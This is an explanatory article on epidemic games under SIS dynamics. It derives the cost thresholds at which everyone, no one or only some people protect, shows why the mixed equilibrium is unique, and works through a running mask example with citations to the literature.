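# Threshold protection costs and the mixed equilibrium in epidemic games: when all, none or some people protect

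## What do people choose between in an epidemic game?

An epidemic game is a mathematical model in which people decide whether to protect themselves against an infection whose spread depends on what everyone decides. Economists, mathematical biologists and control engineers use such games to predict how many people will wear masks, keep their distance or get vaccinated when nobody forces them to. When more people protect themselves, less infection circulates, so each person has less reason to do so.

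A person deciding whether to wear a mask while an infection circulates chooses between the expense and discomfort of the mask and a higher chance of falling ill. How much higher depends on how many people are currently infectious, which in turn depends on how many others have been wearing masks. The best choice therefore depends on other people's behavior as well as the price of the mask and the severity of the disease.

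### How the infection spreads

The simplest disease model for an epidemic game is the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model. Each person is either susceptible, meaning healthy but able to catch the infection, or infected. Infected people become susceptible again as soon as they recover, because the infection leaves no immunity. Gonorrhoea roughly fits this model, but measles does not because it leaves lasting immunity.

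Write I for the fraction of the population that is infected, so that 1 − I is susceptible, and z for the protected share, the fraction of susceptible people who protect. The infected fraction then changes over time at the rate

dI/dt = β(1 − I)(1 − z + αz)I − γI.

The first term counts new infections. The transmission rate β is the rate at which one infected person would infect others if all of them were susceptible and unprotected. The factor 1 − z + αz adjusts for protection. An unprotected person counts in full, and a protected person counts only as α, the fraction of the infection risk that remains. A perfect mask has α = 0, a useless one has α = 1, and a mask that halves the risk has α = 0.5. The second term counts recoveries, which occur at rate γ, so an infection lasts 1/γ on average. *Epidemic Propagation under Evolutionary Behavioral Dynamics* (Satapathi, Dhar and colleagues, 2022)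 uses the same equation with a further factor for masks on infected people, but its z is the unprotected share.

The ratio R0 = β/γ is the number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible and unprotected. Protection cuts it to R0(1 − z + αz). If that product is above 1, a few cases grow into many, until so few susceptible people remain that new infections only just replace recoveries. Setting dI/dt to zero and dividing by I gives the level at which this happens:

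I*(z) = 1 − 1/[R0(1 − z + αz)].

This is the endemic level I*(z), the constant fraction of people infected in the long run when a share z protects. Above this level, recoveries outnumber new infections, and below it, new infections outnumber recoveries, so the infected fraction returns to I*(z) after a disturbance. If the product is 1 or less, the infection dies out.

Suppose a hypothetical disease has a transmission rate β of 0.3 per day and a recovery rate γ of 0.1 per day, so that an infection lasts ten days on average and R0 is 3. Masks halve a susceptible person's risk of infection. If nobody wears a mask, the infected share of the population settles at two thirds. It falls to about 56% if half of the susceptible people wear masks, and to one third if they all do.

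### What protection costs and what it saves

Let C be the protection cost, what a susceptible person pays per unit of time to stay protected, and let ρ be the loss from one infection in the same units. These can be money, or any scale on which a person can compare a day in a mask with a bout of illness. An unprotected person catches the infection at the rate βI, and a protected person at the rate αβI. The two payoffs are

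protected: −C − αρβI

unprotected: −ρβI.

Both payoffs are negative because the game includes only costs. *Bi-Virus SIS Epidemic Propagation under Mutation and Game-theoretic Protection Adoption* (Maitra, Hota and Srivastava, 2025) gives these payoffs for two strains of a virus at once, and its formulas reduce to those above when there is only one strain.

Suppose a mask costs 1.5 a day and an infection costs 20. When two thirds of the population is infected, a person without a mask catches the infection at a rate of 0.2 per day and expects to lose 4 a day. Wearing a mask halves that loss to 2, and the cost of the mask brings the total to 3.5, so wearing it is worthwhile. When only one third is infected, the expected total is 2 a day without the mask and 2.5 with it, so wearing it is no longer worthwhile.

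Payoffs of this kind are myopic. They include only the current cost and the current risk, and leave out later effects, such as the fact that a person who falls ill today cannot catch the infection again until they recover. People with foresight would weigh those effects too, which changes the costs at which they start and stop protecting. The myopic version is still the usual starting point because the decision then depends on one number, the current infected fraction, which everybody can in principle observe.

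A person choosing between the two options needs only the difference between them, which is

(1 − α)ρβI − C.

Only the difference between the payoffs of protecting and not protecting affects a person's choice. If everyone paid the same health insurance premium, masked or not, both payoffs would fall by the same amount and nobody would choose differently. The gain from protecting is the expected infection loss that a person avoids. A susceptible person does better to protect when this gain exceeds the cost of protecting, C, and does better not to when the gain is less than C.

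Dividing by ρ turns the rule into (1 − α)βI > C/ρ. Doubling both the cost of the mask and the loss from illness therefore changes no decision, and neither does switching from euros to dollars. Once the disease and the residual risk are fixed, only the ratio C/ρ matters. This ratio is the smallest cut in the infection rate that makes protection worth its cost, which in the example is 1.5/20, or 0.075 infections per day. Modellers use this to remove a parameter. *Mathematical model of voluntary vaccination against schistosomiasis*, which studies a disease caused by parasitic worms, sets the cost of an infection to 1 and expresses the cost of the vaccine as a fraction of it.

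The comparison does not depend on the SIS model either. It also appears in *Changes in behaviour when adherers to an intervention experience a different epidemic* (2026), which uses a model with temporary immunity after recovery, births and deaths. Protection there has effectiveness e = 1 − α and is worthwhile when e > C/(ρβI). A different disease model changes the endemic level in the formula but not the formula itself. In a network where some people have many more contacts than others, the number of contacts also matters. In *Game-Theoretic Protection Adoption Against Networked SIS Epidemics* (2024), people protect once the infection pressure around them passes a threshold that depends on how many contacts they have.

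### Who the players are

In the basic model, only susceptible people are players, because infected people face no further risk of infection and so get no private benefit from a mask. Satapathi and colleagues do give infected people a choice, but going unmasked has a higher fixed cost (for breaking isolation rules, for example) than wearing a mask. Neither cost depends on the epidemic, so in the long run all infected people wear masks, which affects the rest of the game only by lowering the transmission rate.

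The game also has very many players, so one person's choice is too small to change the population's average behaviour. Bauch, Galvani and Earn (2003), in *Group interest versus self-interest in smallpox vaccination policy*, call their model a population game, meaning that a person's payoff depends on that average. A mask wearer in a city of a million can therefore ignore their own effect on the infected fraction. In the population of three that Chen and Toxvaerd (2014) study in *The Economics of Vaccination*, a single vaccination noticeably changes the danger to the other two, and each person has to consider how the others will react. *Rational social distancing in epidemics with uncertain vaccination timing* assumes a large population. It models one representative person responding to an epidemic they cannot influence, then requires the population to behave as that person does.

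Satapathi and colleagues point out that the classical theory of population games assumes a fixed set of players, whereas in an epidemic the number of players keeps changing as people leave the game when they fall ill and return when they recover. One way around this problem is to consider only situations in which the disease has reached a steady state.

### The stationary Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a pattern of choices in which no one gains by switching alone. A stationary Nash equilibrium consists of a protected share z and an infected fraction I that meet two conditions: I is the long-run infection level that z produces, and no susceptible person gains by switching while I stays at that level. *Optimal Bayesian Persuasion for Containing SIS Epidemics* (2024) uses the same two conditions for its one-strain game.

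With the payoffs above, the second part becomes a condition on z. Once the infection has settled at I*(z), its level for a given z, the gain from protecting is G(z) = (1 − α)ρβI*(z).

- If z = 0, nobody protects, and G(0) must be no greater than C. Otherwise someone would gain by putting on a mask.
- If z = 1, everyone protects, and G(1) must be at least C. Otherwise someone would gain by taking the mask off.
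- If z lies strictly between 0 and 1, G(z) must equal C exactly.

In a mixed equilibrium, some people protect themselves and others don't, so the gain from protection must equal its cost, C. If the gain were even slightly above C, every unprotected person would do better to protect themselves, and if it were slightly below, every protected person would do better to stop.

In the mask example, C = 1.5 and ρ = 20. If nobody wears a mask (z = 0), the gain from wearing one is 2, which is more than the cost, so this is not an equilibrium. If everyone wears one (z = 1), the gain is 1, which is less than the cost, so this is not an equilibrium either. At z = 1/2 the gain is about 1.67, so people without masks would do better to wear them. At z = 2/3 the infected fraction settles at one half, the gain is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 20 = 1.5, and nobody has a reason to change. Everyone would wear a mask in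 equilibrium if C were below 1, and nobody would if it were above 2.

If R0 is 1 or less, the infection disappears whatever people do. The gain from protection is then zero, so any positive cost exceeds it, and Maitra and colleagues note that going unprotected is the only equilibrium.

Ma (2024), in *Vaccination Equilibrium*, gives a helpful way to read such definitions. Suppose everyone expects a certain share of the population to be vaccinated and makes the best choice given that expectation. The expected share is an equilibrium if those choices add up to the same share. This doesn't explain how people would arrive at the equilibrium, which Ma remarks may take some learning.

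### Where the idea came from

Chen and Toxvaerd trace the first economic models of epidemic control to the early 1970s, when mathematicians worked out how a central planner should act if it decided every vaccination. These models were not games. According to Chen and Toxvaerd, Fine and Clarkson seem to have been the first to analyse formally what happens when individuals decide for themselves. In *Individual versus public priorities in the determination of optimal vaccination policies*, Fine and Clarkson (1986) concluded that under a broad range of conditions rational and informed individuals would choose a lower vaccine uptake than the community would choose acting as a whole. They applied the result to thirty years of whooping cough vaccination in England, using uptake to measure how the public's view of the vaccine's risks had changed.

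Brito, Sheshinski and Intriligator (1991), in *Externalities and compulsary vaccinations*, brought the problem into mainstream economics, using a very large population whose members differ in how costly they find the vaccine. They showed that free choice is better than compelling everyone, which is compatible with Fine and Clarkson's result. People who would choose the vaccine anyway are immune under either policy, so they lose nothing when others decline it, and those who decline it get the option they prefer. Free choice still falls short of the best outcome, which would require some people, though not all, to vaccinate against their own preference.

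Both of these were models of vaccination. The model in Geoffard and Philipson (1996), *Rational Epidemics and Their Public Control*, is closer to the mask example because people decide repeatedly whether to protect as the epidemic goes on. Philipson (1999), in *Economic Epidemiology and Infectious Diseases*, explains the resulting rule: a person starts to protect only when the infected fraction reaches a "reservation prevalence", which rises with the cost of protection and falls with the cost of infection. It also depends on how much people care about the future, because people in that model look ahead. For myopic people, the threshold is the infected fraction at which the two payoffs are equal, C/[(1 − α)ρβ], which is one half in the mask example.

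Philipson also offers some evidence that people behave this way. In a survey that followed unmarried men in San Francisco from 1983 to 1992, the rate at which uninfected men caught HIV fell while the share of infected men rose. If behaviour had stayed the same, the rate should have gone up. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the men at highest risk may have caught the virus first, and Philipson acknowledges that such unobserved differences can produce the same pattern.

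In 2003, when the United States was debating smallpox vaccination against a possible bioterrorist attack, Bauch and colleagues combined the game with a detailed epidemic model. People could get vaccinated in advance or wait and seek the vaccine if an attack came. With a 1% chance of attack and a vaccine that kills one person in a million, 19% of the population vaccinated in advance at equilibrium, while 47% would have minimised deaths. Expected deaths were 54% higher at the equilibrium than at that minimum. The 19% depends heavily on the assumed risk of attack. Polls at the time found that about 60% of Americans would choose the vaccine, and Bauch and colleagues calculated that their model gives that figure if people put the chance of attack at 4.7%.

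## At what cost does everyone protect, no one, or only some?

In the mask example, everyone wears a mask if it costs less than 1 a day, and nobody does if it costs more than 2. This is because a mask saves its wearer 1 a day when everyone else wears one, and 2 a day when nobody else does and infection is at its most common.

### The two threshold costs

Write w(z) = 1 − (1 − α)z for the factor by which protection cuts transmission. It equals 1 when nobody protects and α when everybody does. The endemic level is then

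I*(z) = 1 − γ/(βw(z))

as long as βw(z) is greater than γ. Otherwise the infection dies out and I*(z) is zero. Putting this into the gain from protecting gives

G(z) = (1 − α)ρβI*(z) = (1 − α)ρ(β − γ/w(z)).

As more people protect, w(z) falls, γ/w(z) grows and the gain shrinks. The gain is therefore largest at z = 0 and smallest at z = 1, and these two values are the threshold costs:

upper threshold: G(0) = (1 − α)ρ(β − γ)

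lower threshold: G(1) = (1 − α)ρ(β − γ/α).

The last bracket in each formula is the rate at which an unprotected person catches the infection. The lower formula holds only if αβ is greater than γ, meaning the infection survives even when everyone protects. Otherwise, G(1) is zero.

The arithmetic is easier if time is measured in periods of ten days, the average length of an infection, and costs are measured as multiples of the loss from one infection. The same disease then has β = 3, γ = 1 and ρ = 1. A mask at 1.5 a day costs 15 per period, which is 0.75 of the loss of 20. The upper threshold becomes 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1 and the lower one 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5. Doubling a cost in these units gives the daily price.

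For any disease, the same change of units leaves only R0, the residual risk α, and the relative cost C/(ργ), which is the cost of staying protected for the length of one infection divided by the loss from that infection. The thresholds for this relative cost are (1 − α)(R0 − 1) and (1 − α)(R0 − 1/α).

Satapathi, Dhar and colleagues (2022), in *Coupled Evolutionary Behavioral and Disease Dynamics under Reinfection Risk*, draw the same boundaries with infection levels instead of costs. They compare the infected fraction at which protecting and not protecting have equal payoffs with the endemic levels when everyone protects and when no one does. In the mask example, the payoffs are equal at one half, which lies between the endemic levels of one third with everyone protecting and two thirds with no one protecting, so only some people protect.

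### Three ranges of cost

Suppose a mask costs 0.25, which is below the lower threshold. Even if all other susceptible people wear masks, a third of the population is infected and a mask saves its wearer 0.5, twice what it costs. If fewer people wear masks, infection is more common and a mask saves more. Wearing one is the better choice whatever others do, so in equilibrium everyone wears one.

At a cost of 1.25, above the upper threshold, nobody wears a mask in equilibrium. A mask saves the wearer at most 1, when nobody else wears one, so each person does better without it.

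Between the thresholds, the best choice depends on what others do. At a cost of 0.75, the original 1.5 a day, neither everyone protecting nor no one protecting is an equilibrium. The gain from protection falls steadily from 1 to 0.5 as the protected share rises, so it equals 0.75 at exactly one share. Maitra and colleagues prove the corresponding result for two strains at once.

A cost exactly equal to a threshold adds no further equilibria. At a cost of 1, z = 0 is an equilibrium because a person surrounded by unmasked people is equally well off with or without a mask. It is the only one, because if even a small share of people wore masks, infection would fall, the gain from wearing a mask would drop below 1, and the wearers would do better to stop. At a cost of 0.5, universal masking is the only equilibrium, because with any smaller share the gain would exceed 0.5 and the people without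 masks would do better to wear them.

Vaccination games have the same structure. *Voluntary vaccination may not stop monkeypox outbreak* uses an incentive function in place of G(z) − C. If the function is negative when no one vaccinates, nobody vaccinates at equilibrium. If it is still positive when people vaccinate at the maximum rate, they vaccinate at that rate. Otherwise, the equilibrium is a rate at which the function equals zero.

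All these comparisons assume that infection has settled at its endemic level. Early in an outbreak, when few people are infected, nobody has much reason to wear even a low-cost mask. At a cost of 0.25, a mask becomes worthwhile only once a sixth of the population is infected. People who react to the current infection level would therefore go without masks at first and put them on later.

### Solving for the share in between

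When the cost lies between the thresholds, the equilibrium share follows in three steps.

1. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives the infected fraction at which people are indifferent: I = C/[(1 − α)ρβ].
2. The endemic level has to equal this fraction. Solving 1 − γ/(βw) = I for w gives w = γ/[β(1 − I)].
3. Since w = 1 − (1 − α)z, the protected share is z = (1 − w)/(1 − α).

Put together, the steps give

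z = [1 − γ/(β − C/((1 − α)ρ))]/(1 − α).

At a cost of 0.75, the infected fraction is 0.75/1.5 = 0.5, so the factor w must be 1/(3 × 0.5) = 2/3. The protected share of susceptible people is then (1/3)/0.5 = 2/3. Because half of the population is infected, mask wearers make up only a third of the whole population.

The formula gives 1 at the lower threshold and 0 at the upper one, so the share who protect changes without a jump as the cost crosses either. Outside this range, it gives shares above 1 or below 0, which have no meaning. The table lists the equilibrium at several costs.

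| Cost of a mask | Price per day | Share of susceptible people who protect | Share of population infected | Gain from a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 100% | 33% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 (lower threshold) | 1.00 | 100% | 33% | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 89% | 40% | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 67% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 33% | 60% | 0.9 |
| 1 (upper threshold) | 2.00 | 0% | 67% | 1 |
| 1.25 | 2.50 | 0% | 67% | 1 |

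The share of susceptible people who wear masks falls faster as the cost rises. When the cost rises from 0.5 to 0.75, a third of them stop wearing masks, and when it rises from 0.75 to 1, the remaining two thirds stop. Both increases raise the infected fraction at which a mask is worth its cost by the same amount. But when few people wear masks, infection is already widespread, and one more person without a mask adds little to it. Many more people then have to stop before infection is high enough to make masks worthwhile for the rest.

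The distance between the thresholds depends mainly on how well the protection works. Where both formulas apply, it is ργ(1 − α)²/α, which is 0.5 in the example. A mask that removes only a tenth of the risk (α = 0.9) has thresholds of about 0.19 and 0.20, so at nearly every cost either everyone wears it or no one does. Because such a mask barely changes how much infection circulates, one person's reason to wear it is almost the same whatever other people do.

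Whether everyone, some people or no one protects at a given cost also depends on the disease. Satapathi and colleagues set the cost of protection at 1, the loss from infection at 80, the residual risk at 0.5 and the transmission rate at 0.15, the rate for infected people who wear masks. They vary the recovery rate, γ. The lower threshold is then 6 − 80γ and the upper one is 6 − 40γ. A cost of 1 is below both thresholds if γ is under 0.0625, so everyone protects, and above both if γ is over 0.125, so no one does. Their simulations match this. Everyone ends up protected at a recovery rate of 0.05, some people do at 0.1, and nobody does at 0.13, although the infection persists. At 0.2 the infection dies out.

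### When universal protection would end the epidemic

In the simulation with a recovery rate of 0.1, R0 is 1.5 and αR0 is 0.75. If every susceptible person protected, each case would lead to less than one new case and the epidemic would end. At equilibrium, only 40% of susceptible people protect, and a sixth of the population is infected.

The same thing happens whenever R0 is above 1 but αR0 is 1 or less. If everyone protects, the infection disappears, and anyone who stops protecting saves the cost without risking infection. Universal protection is therefore not an equilibrium at any positive cost, and the lower threshold is zero. The formula for G(1) gives a negative number here, which means the endemic level it uses does not exist. Maitra and colleagues leave this case out of their theorem because it would only add to the number of cases, but Satapathi and colleagues include it in theirs.

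This case arises in the running example if a better mask lets through only a quarter of the risk, so that α = 0.25 and αR0 = 0.75. The upper threshold rises to 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 because a better mask is worth more. At costs between 0 and 1.5, some but not all people wear it, and the formula for the share still applies. At a cost of 0.75, two thirds of susceptible people wear the mask, the same share as wore the ordinary one at that cost, but a third of the population is infected instead of half.

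The two masks differ most when their cost is low. At a cost of 0.25, everyone wears the ordinary mask and a third of the population is infected. With the better mask at the same cost, 83% of susceptible people wear it and 11% of the population is infected. At a cost of 0.01, 88.7% wear the better mask and 0.4% of the population is infected.

However low the cost goes, the share wearing the better mask never reaches 100%. As C approaches zero, it approaches

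(1 − 1/R0)/(1 − α),

which here is (2/3)/0.75 = 8/9. This is the smallest share that brings R0w(z) down to 1 and so ends the epidemic. For protection that works completely, α is zero and the expression becomes 1 − 1/R0. *A game-theoretic model of lymphatic filariasis prevention*, about a disease that mosquitoes carry, has a limit of the same form, with R0 replaced by the reproduction number in the absence of personal protection.

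If the mask is free, any share of susceptible people wearing it from 8/9 to 1 is an equilibrium. Once 8/9 wear it, the infection is gone, so the rest lose nothing whether they wear one or not. Any positive cost, however small, rules out all of these equilibria.

This argument leads to a common pessimistic conclusion about voluntary vaccination. *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination* explains that if the vaccine carries any risk, coverage above the level needed for eradication cannot be an equilibrium, because a small group could do better by declining the vaccine. The same reasoning should in principle apply even to smallpox, which killed a large fraction of the people it infected, as long as the chance of catching it is small enough.

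How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the shortfall, which can be tiny. *Ebola could be eradicated through voluntary vaccination* (Brettin, Rossi–Goldthorpe and colleagues, 2018) models a vaccine that works completely but wears off after a year on average. In its game, too, people vaccinate at the rate needed for herd immunity (enough immune people to stop the disease from spreading) only if the vaccine costs nothing. Above some maximum cost, nobody vaccinates. If the vaccine protects for about one year of a 60-year life, the paper's formulas give a maximum below 1/61, or about 1.6%, of the cost of catching Ebola.

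But Ebola kills roughly half of the people who catch it, so Brettin and colleagues expect the relative cost of the vaccine to be very low. They find that voluntary vaccination then falls negligibly short of herd immunity, and they argue that public education could close the gap. Their optimistic title is therefore compatible with the pessimistic conclusion, because some infection remains in the game at any positive cost, and eradication depends on measures outside the game, such as education.

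When R0 is 1 or less, the upper threshold is also zero, so nobody protects at any positive cost. *Pulsating-campaigns of human prophylaxis driven by risk perception palliate oscillations* (2019) examines the tipping point, where the infection can only just sustain itself and almost nobody is infected. There, protecting and not protecting have equal payoffs only if protection is free, so the decision game does not move the tipping point from where it would be without any protection.

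*Behavioral Responses to Epidemics in an Online Experiment* cites a theoretical result that, under certain conditions, a disease that would persist if nobody could protect themselves also persists when people can choose whether to do so, whatever the cost or efficacy of the protection. In the experiment, participants faced a virtual disease and could choose a safe action that blocked it completely. An infection lasted four rounds, so the disease would have died out if all healthy players had chosen the safe action for four rounds. Instead, it appeared to settle at an endemic level in both versions of the game.

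### Why perfect protection is never universal

Perfect protection (α = 0) is the extreme case of elimination, because it makes αR0 zero however contagious the disease is. If every susceptible person wore a perfect mask, nobody would catch the infection and the people already infected would recover, leaving no infections for the masks to prevent. In Satapathi and colleagues' model, the equilibrium in which everyone protects disappears when α is zero.

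*Selfish Response to Epidemic Propagation* (Theodorakopoulos, Le Boudec and Baras, 2010) reaches the same conclusion with a model of computer users who can pay for complete protection against a virus. A user protects when the infected fraction exceeds the cost of protection divided by the cost of infection. If the infected fraction stayed above that threshold, every susceptible user would eventually protect, leaving nobody to infect, and the infection would fall to zero. The infected fraction can therefore exceed the threshold only temporarily, though everyone may want protection during that time.

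Maitra, Paarporn and Eksin (2026), in *SIS Epidemic Containment under Game-theoretic Rational Learning*, show that everyone distancing is not an equilibrium when distancing stops transmission completely. If everyone kept their distance, there would be no infection, and a person who stopped would be strictly better off. This relies on their stated assumption that, when there is no disease, distancing is worse for a person than not distancing. The assumption is reasonable for distancing, which most people find a burden. It is less certain for a cheap mask or a handwashing habit, which some people may keep up out of routine or because others approve. For those people, the protection cost C is zero or negative, and the argument does not apply.

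In a small group, exact indifference is usually impossible because the number of protected people must be a whole number. In *Decentralized Protection Strategies against SIS Epidemics in Networks* (2014), Trajanovski, Hayel and colleagues find the whole-number equilibrium for a network in which every computer is connected to every other. Antivirus software protects a computer completely at a cost C, and an unprotected computer loses H times its long-run probability of infection. The number of unprotected computers at equilibrium is 1/[(1 − C/H)τ], rounded up to a whole number, where τ is the infection rate along one connection divided by the recovery rate. If the result exceeds the size of the network, or if C is at least H, nobody buys the software.

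With 100 computers, τ = 0.03 and software that costs half of H, the formula gives 66.7, so 67 computers stay unprotected. Each of them is infected about 49.5% of the time, just too little to justify the software. If one more owner dropped protection, the 68 unprotected computers would each be infected about 50.2% of the time, and that owner would be better off with the software. At least one computer stays unprotected, however cheap the software and however contagious the virus, because if all the others have the software, the last one can't catch the virus and its owner has no reason to pay.

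Everyone will therefore protect only if protection is imperfect, with a residual risk α above 1/R0, so that the infection survives and people still have something to avoid. The lower threshold, the cost below which everyone protects, is zero at α = 1/R0, rises as the mask gets worse, and falls back to zero when the mask is useless. It peaks at α = 1/√R0, where it equals ργ(√R0 − 1)². With an R0 of 3, the peak is about 0.54ργ, for a mask that lets through 58% of the risk. If a mask costs more than that, about 1.07 a day in the original units, some people will go without it at equilibrium, however well it works.

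## Why can only one intermediate share be an equilibrium?

At a cost between the two thresholds, only one protected share can be an equilibrium, because the gain from protecting shrinks as more people protect and so can equal the cost at most once. If the gain also falls without jumps, from above the cost to below it, it must equal the cost at some share.

In the SIS model, the gain from protecting falls as more people protect because the model has three properties. Each protected share leads to a single, stable level of infection. That level is lower when more people protect, and protection is worth more to a person when infection is more common. Some epidemic models lack one of these properties, and the step at which the argument fails depends on which one is missing.

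### One infection level for each share

The gain G(z) depends on the level at which infection settles. If the same share z could lead to two different levels, G(z) would have two values, and whether protection was worth its cost would depend on how the epidemic started.

In the SIS model, infection always grows below the endemic level and shrinks above it, so for a given share of people protected, the final level doesn't depend on how many people are infected at the start. In the mask example with two thirds of susceptible people protected, an outbreak that starts with 1% of the population infected and one that starts with 90% both end with half the population infected.

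More complicated models often have the same property. *Multi-strain SIS dynamics with coinfection under host population structure* (2026) covers several strains, people who carry more than one strain, and populations divided into groups. If R0 is 1 or less, the infection disappears from any starting point. If R0 is above 1, there is one endemic state, and every epidemic approaches it.

The property can fail when strains differ and cannot all mutate into one another. In the model of *Within-host phenotypic evolution and the population-level control of chronic viral infections* (2019), the endemic states can then form a continuum. The simplest case is two strains that spread and clear at the same rates, with no mutation between them. The total infected fraction always settles at the same level, but the split between the strains stays where it started. If one strain makes people much sicker,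 protection is worth more in a city where that strain arrived first. People in two cities with the same share of mask wearers could then gain different amounts from a mask, and the cities could have different equilibrium shares.

### Less infection when more people protect

The endemic level 1 − γ/(βw(z)) falls as z rises, because w(z) falls. Differentiating the gain shows how fast it falls with each addition to the protected share:

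dG/dz = −(1 − α)²ργ/w(z)².

In the mask example, the slope of the gain from wearing a mask is −0.25 when nobody wears one and −1 when everybody does, measured in multiples of the loss from one infection. An extra 1% of susceptible people in masks therefore lowers everyone's gain by about 0.0025 when almost nobody wears a mask and by about 0.01 when almost everybody does.

The intermediate equilibrium share is unique only if the benefit of protection falls strictly as more people protect. A drug that halves the harm from an infection but does not stop people catching it or passing it on would not meet this condition. However many people take it, two thirds of the population is infected, and the drug saves each person who takes it 1 per period. Both cost thresholds are therefore 1. Everyone takes the drug if it costs less than 1 and nobody does if it costs more, but at a cost of exactly 1 every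 share from zero to 100% is an equilibrium.

An equilibrium must exist if the gain from protection changes continuously with the share of people who protect. Without continuity, there may be none. Suppose a city promised that once half of its susceptible people wore masks, it would hire enough contact tracers to cut infection sharply. The gain from a mask could then jump from above its cost to below it at exactly one half. If fewer than half wore masks, the others would want to put one on, and if half or more did, the wearers would want to take theirs off, so no share would be an equilibrium.

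Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, shows more generally that every population game with continuous payoffs has at least one Nash equilibrium. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which establishes that an equilibrium exists but not how many there are. Sandholm adds that equilibrium is least convincing as a prediction in games where existence depends on such a theorem. The mask game doesn't need the theorem, because an equilibrium exists if the gain passes from one side of the cost to the other.

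The argument also holds when universal protection would end the epidemic. The gain from protection then falls to zero at the share where the infection dies out, and stays at zero for all larger shares. Because the cost is positive, it can equal the gain only where the gain is still falling, so at most one intermediate share can be an equilibrium.

### Gains and costs that depend on other people directly

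In the mask game, other people's choices affect a person only through the infected fraction, and the gain from protecting rises in proportion to that fraction. The gain might not rise if, once infection was very common, people decided that they would catch it whatever they did.

In the 2026 distancing model of Maitra and colleagues, a person's payoff depends directly on whether the people they meet are distancing, as well as on the infected fraction. Each fixed share of distancers still has one stable endemic level, but this no longer guarantees a single equilibrium, so their uniqueness results also require certain inequalities between the payoffs. If half the population distances at equilibrium, these inequalities ensure that distancing has at least as high a payoff as not distancing when fewer than half distance, and no higher a payoff when more than half do.

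The cost of protecting may also depend on what other people do. *Nash SIR* (2020) models an epidemic in which a person gives up less by staying at home when others stay at home too. The gain from staying at home also falls, because a person who goes out meets fewer others. There is still only one equilibrium at each moment, because the gain falls proportionally more than the cost. If everyone distances, the gain falls by the full proportion of contacts that distancing removes, but part of the cost does not depend on what others do.

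Suppose distancing halves a person's contacts. The gain from distancing falls from 1 if nobody else distances to 0.5 if everyone does. The cost has a fixed part of 0.3 and a part that falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the total falls from 0.8 to 0.55. Both gain and cost fall linearly as the share of people distancing grows, and they are equal only when that share is 80%. For there to be only one such share, the difference between gain and cost must cross zero only once, and the simplest way to get this is a falling gain with a constant cost.

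The argument above applies to one share at one infection level. When people choose a plan for a whole epidemic, there is no single z to solve for. In *Social Distancing Equilibria in Games under Conventional SI Dynamics* (2026), infected people never recover, so the infected fraction only rises and no protected share produces an endemic level between zero and 100%. A strategy in that model is a schedule of distancing over time, and the uniqueness of the Nash equilibrium has to be proved separately.

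The argument is also longer when people differ in how many contacts they have, because each number of contacts has its own protected share. *Game-Theoretic Protection Adoption Against Networked SIS Epidemics* first determines who would protect at each state of the epidemic, then puts those choices into the disease equations and shows that infection can settle at only one endemic state.

### Strategic substitutes

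Economists call decisions strategic substitutes when one person taking an action makes it less worthwhile for others to take it. Decisions to wear a mask in the SIS model are substitutes. Decisions are strategic complements when one person taking an action makes it more worthwhile for others, as with a technical standard that becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

With complements, an action becomes more attractive as more people choose it, so there can be several equilibria. If everyone uses one standard, each person does best to use it, and the same may be true of a rival standard. But Sandholm shows that games with complements have a lowest and a highest equilibrium, with any others in between, so there is only one equilibrium if the lowest and highest are the same.

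Whether protection decisions are substitutes or complements can depend on public policy. *EPROACH* (2021) models vaccination during COVID, when a place could move from restrictions to reopening. If the regime never changes, vaccination decisions are substitutes. If vaccination can bring about reopening and social distancing is effective enough, they become complements, because each person's vaccination helps bring about the reopening that others are also waiting for. This condition depends on how effective the distancing policy is, not on how much people would gain from reopening.

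### Contractive games and potential functions

Game theorists have a general name for games in which popular choices lose their advantage. Write x and y for two possible ways in which a population divides itself among its options, and F(x) and F(y) for the lists of payoffs at each. A game is contractive if

(y − x)·(F(y) − F(x)) ≤ 0

for every such pair. The dot means that one multiplies the change in each option's share by the change in its payoff and adds up the results. With only two options, protecting and not protecting, the cost C cancels and the condition becomes

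(z₂ − z₁)(G(z₂) − G(z₁)) ≤ 0

for any two protected shares z₁ and z₂. This holds when the gain falls as the share rises. If the gain falls strictly, the inequality is strict whenever the two shares differ, and Sandholm shows that such a game has exactly one equilibrium. The payoffs here are the ones people face once infection has settled.

Older work calls these games "stable games", a name that comes from *Stable Games and their Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2009). The paper describes them as having self-defeating externalities, meaning that when people switch from one option to another, the option they join improves no more than the option they leave.

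In the mask example, masking by everyone else cuts the daily loss from 4 to 2 for a person without a mask, but only from 3.5 to 2.5 for a wearer. The more people wear masks, the less a person gains by wearing one.

A second way to see the uniqueness uses a potential function, a single function whose slope records everyone's incentive to switch. Sandholm (2000), in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets*, shows that every game with one population, two options and continuous payoffs has one. For the mask game, the slope has to be G(z) − C, so the potential is the area between the gain curve and the cost, measured from zero up to z. Integrating gives

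f(z) = [(1 − α)ρβ − C]z + ργ ln w(z).

In the mask example at a cost of 0.75, this is f(z) = 0.75z + ln(1 − z/2). It is 0 when nobody wears a mask, about 0.068 when a third of susceptible people do, 0.095 at two thirds, and 0.057 when everyone does. The function is concave, so its slope keeps falling as z increases, and it has only one peak, at the equilibrium share of two thirds. At a cost of 0.25, the function is still rising at z = 1, so its highest point is where everyone wears a mask. At a cost of 1.25, it falls from z = 0, so its highest point is where nobody does.

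If the gain from protection rose with the protected share, the potential would be lowest at a mixed equilibrium. Sandholm (2000) gives an example in which people meet in pairs and each earns 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. An even split is an equilibrium, but its potential is 0.25, compared with 0.5 when everyone makes the same choice. Once one choice has a slight majority, everyone does better by joining it.

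The potential peaks at the share where nobody wants to switch, but that share may leave everyone worse off than some other share would. The potential is proportional to people's total payoff only in special classes of game, and the mask game is not one of them.

### Two strains that mutate into each other

A virus often circulates in several strains. More protection lowers total infection, but it might also change the mix of strains. If the mix shifted towards more harmful strains, the gain from protecting could rise even as fewer people were infected.

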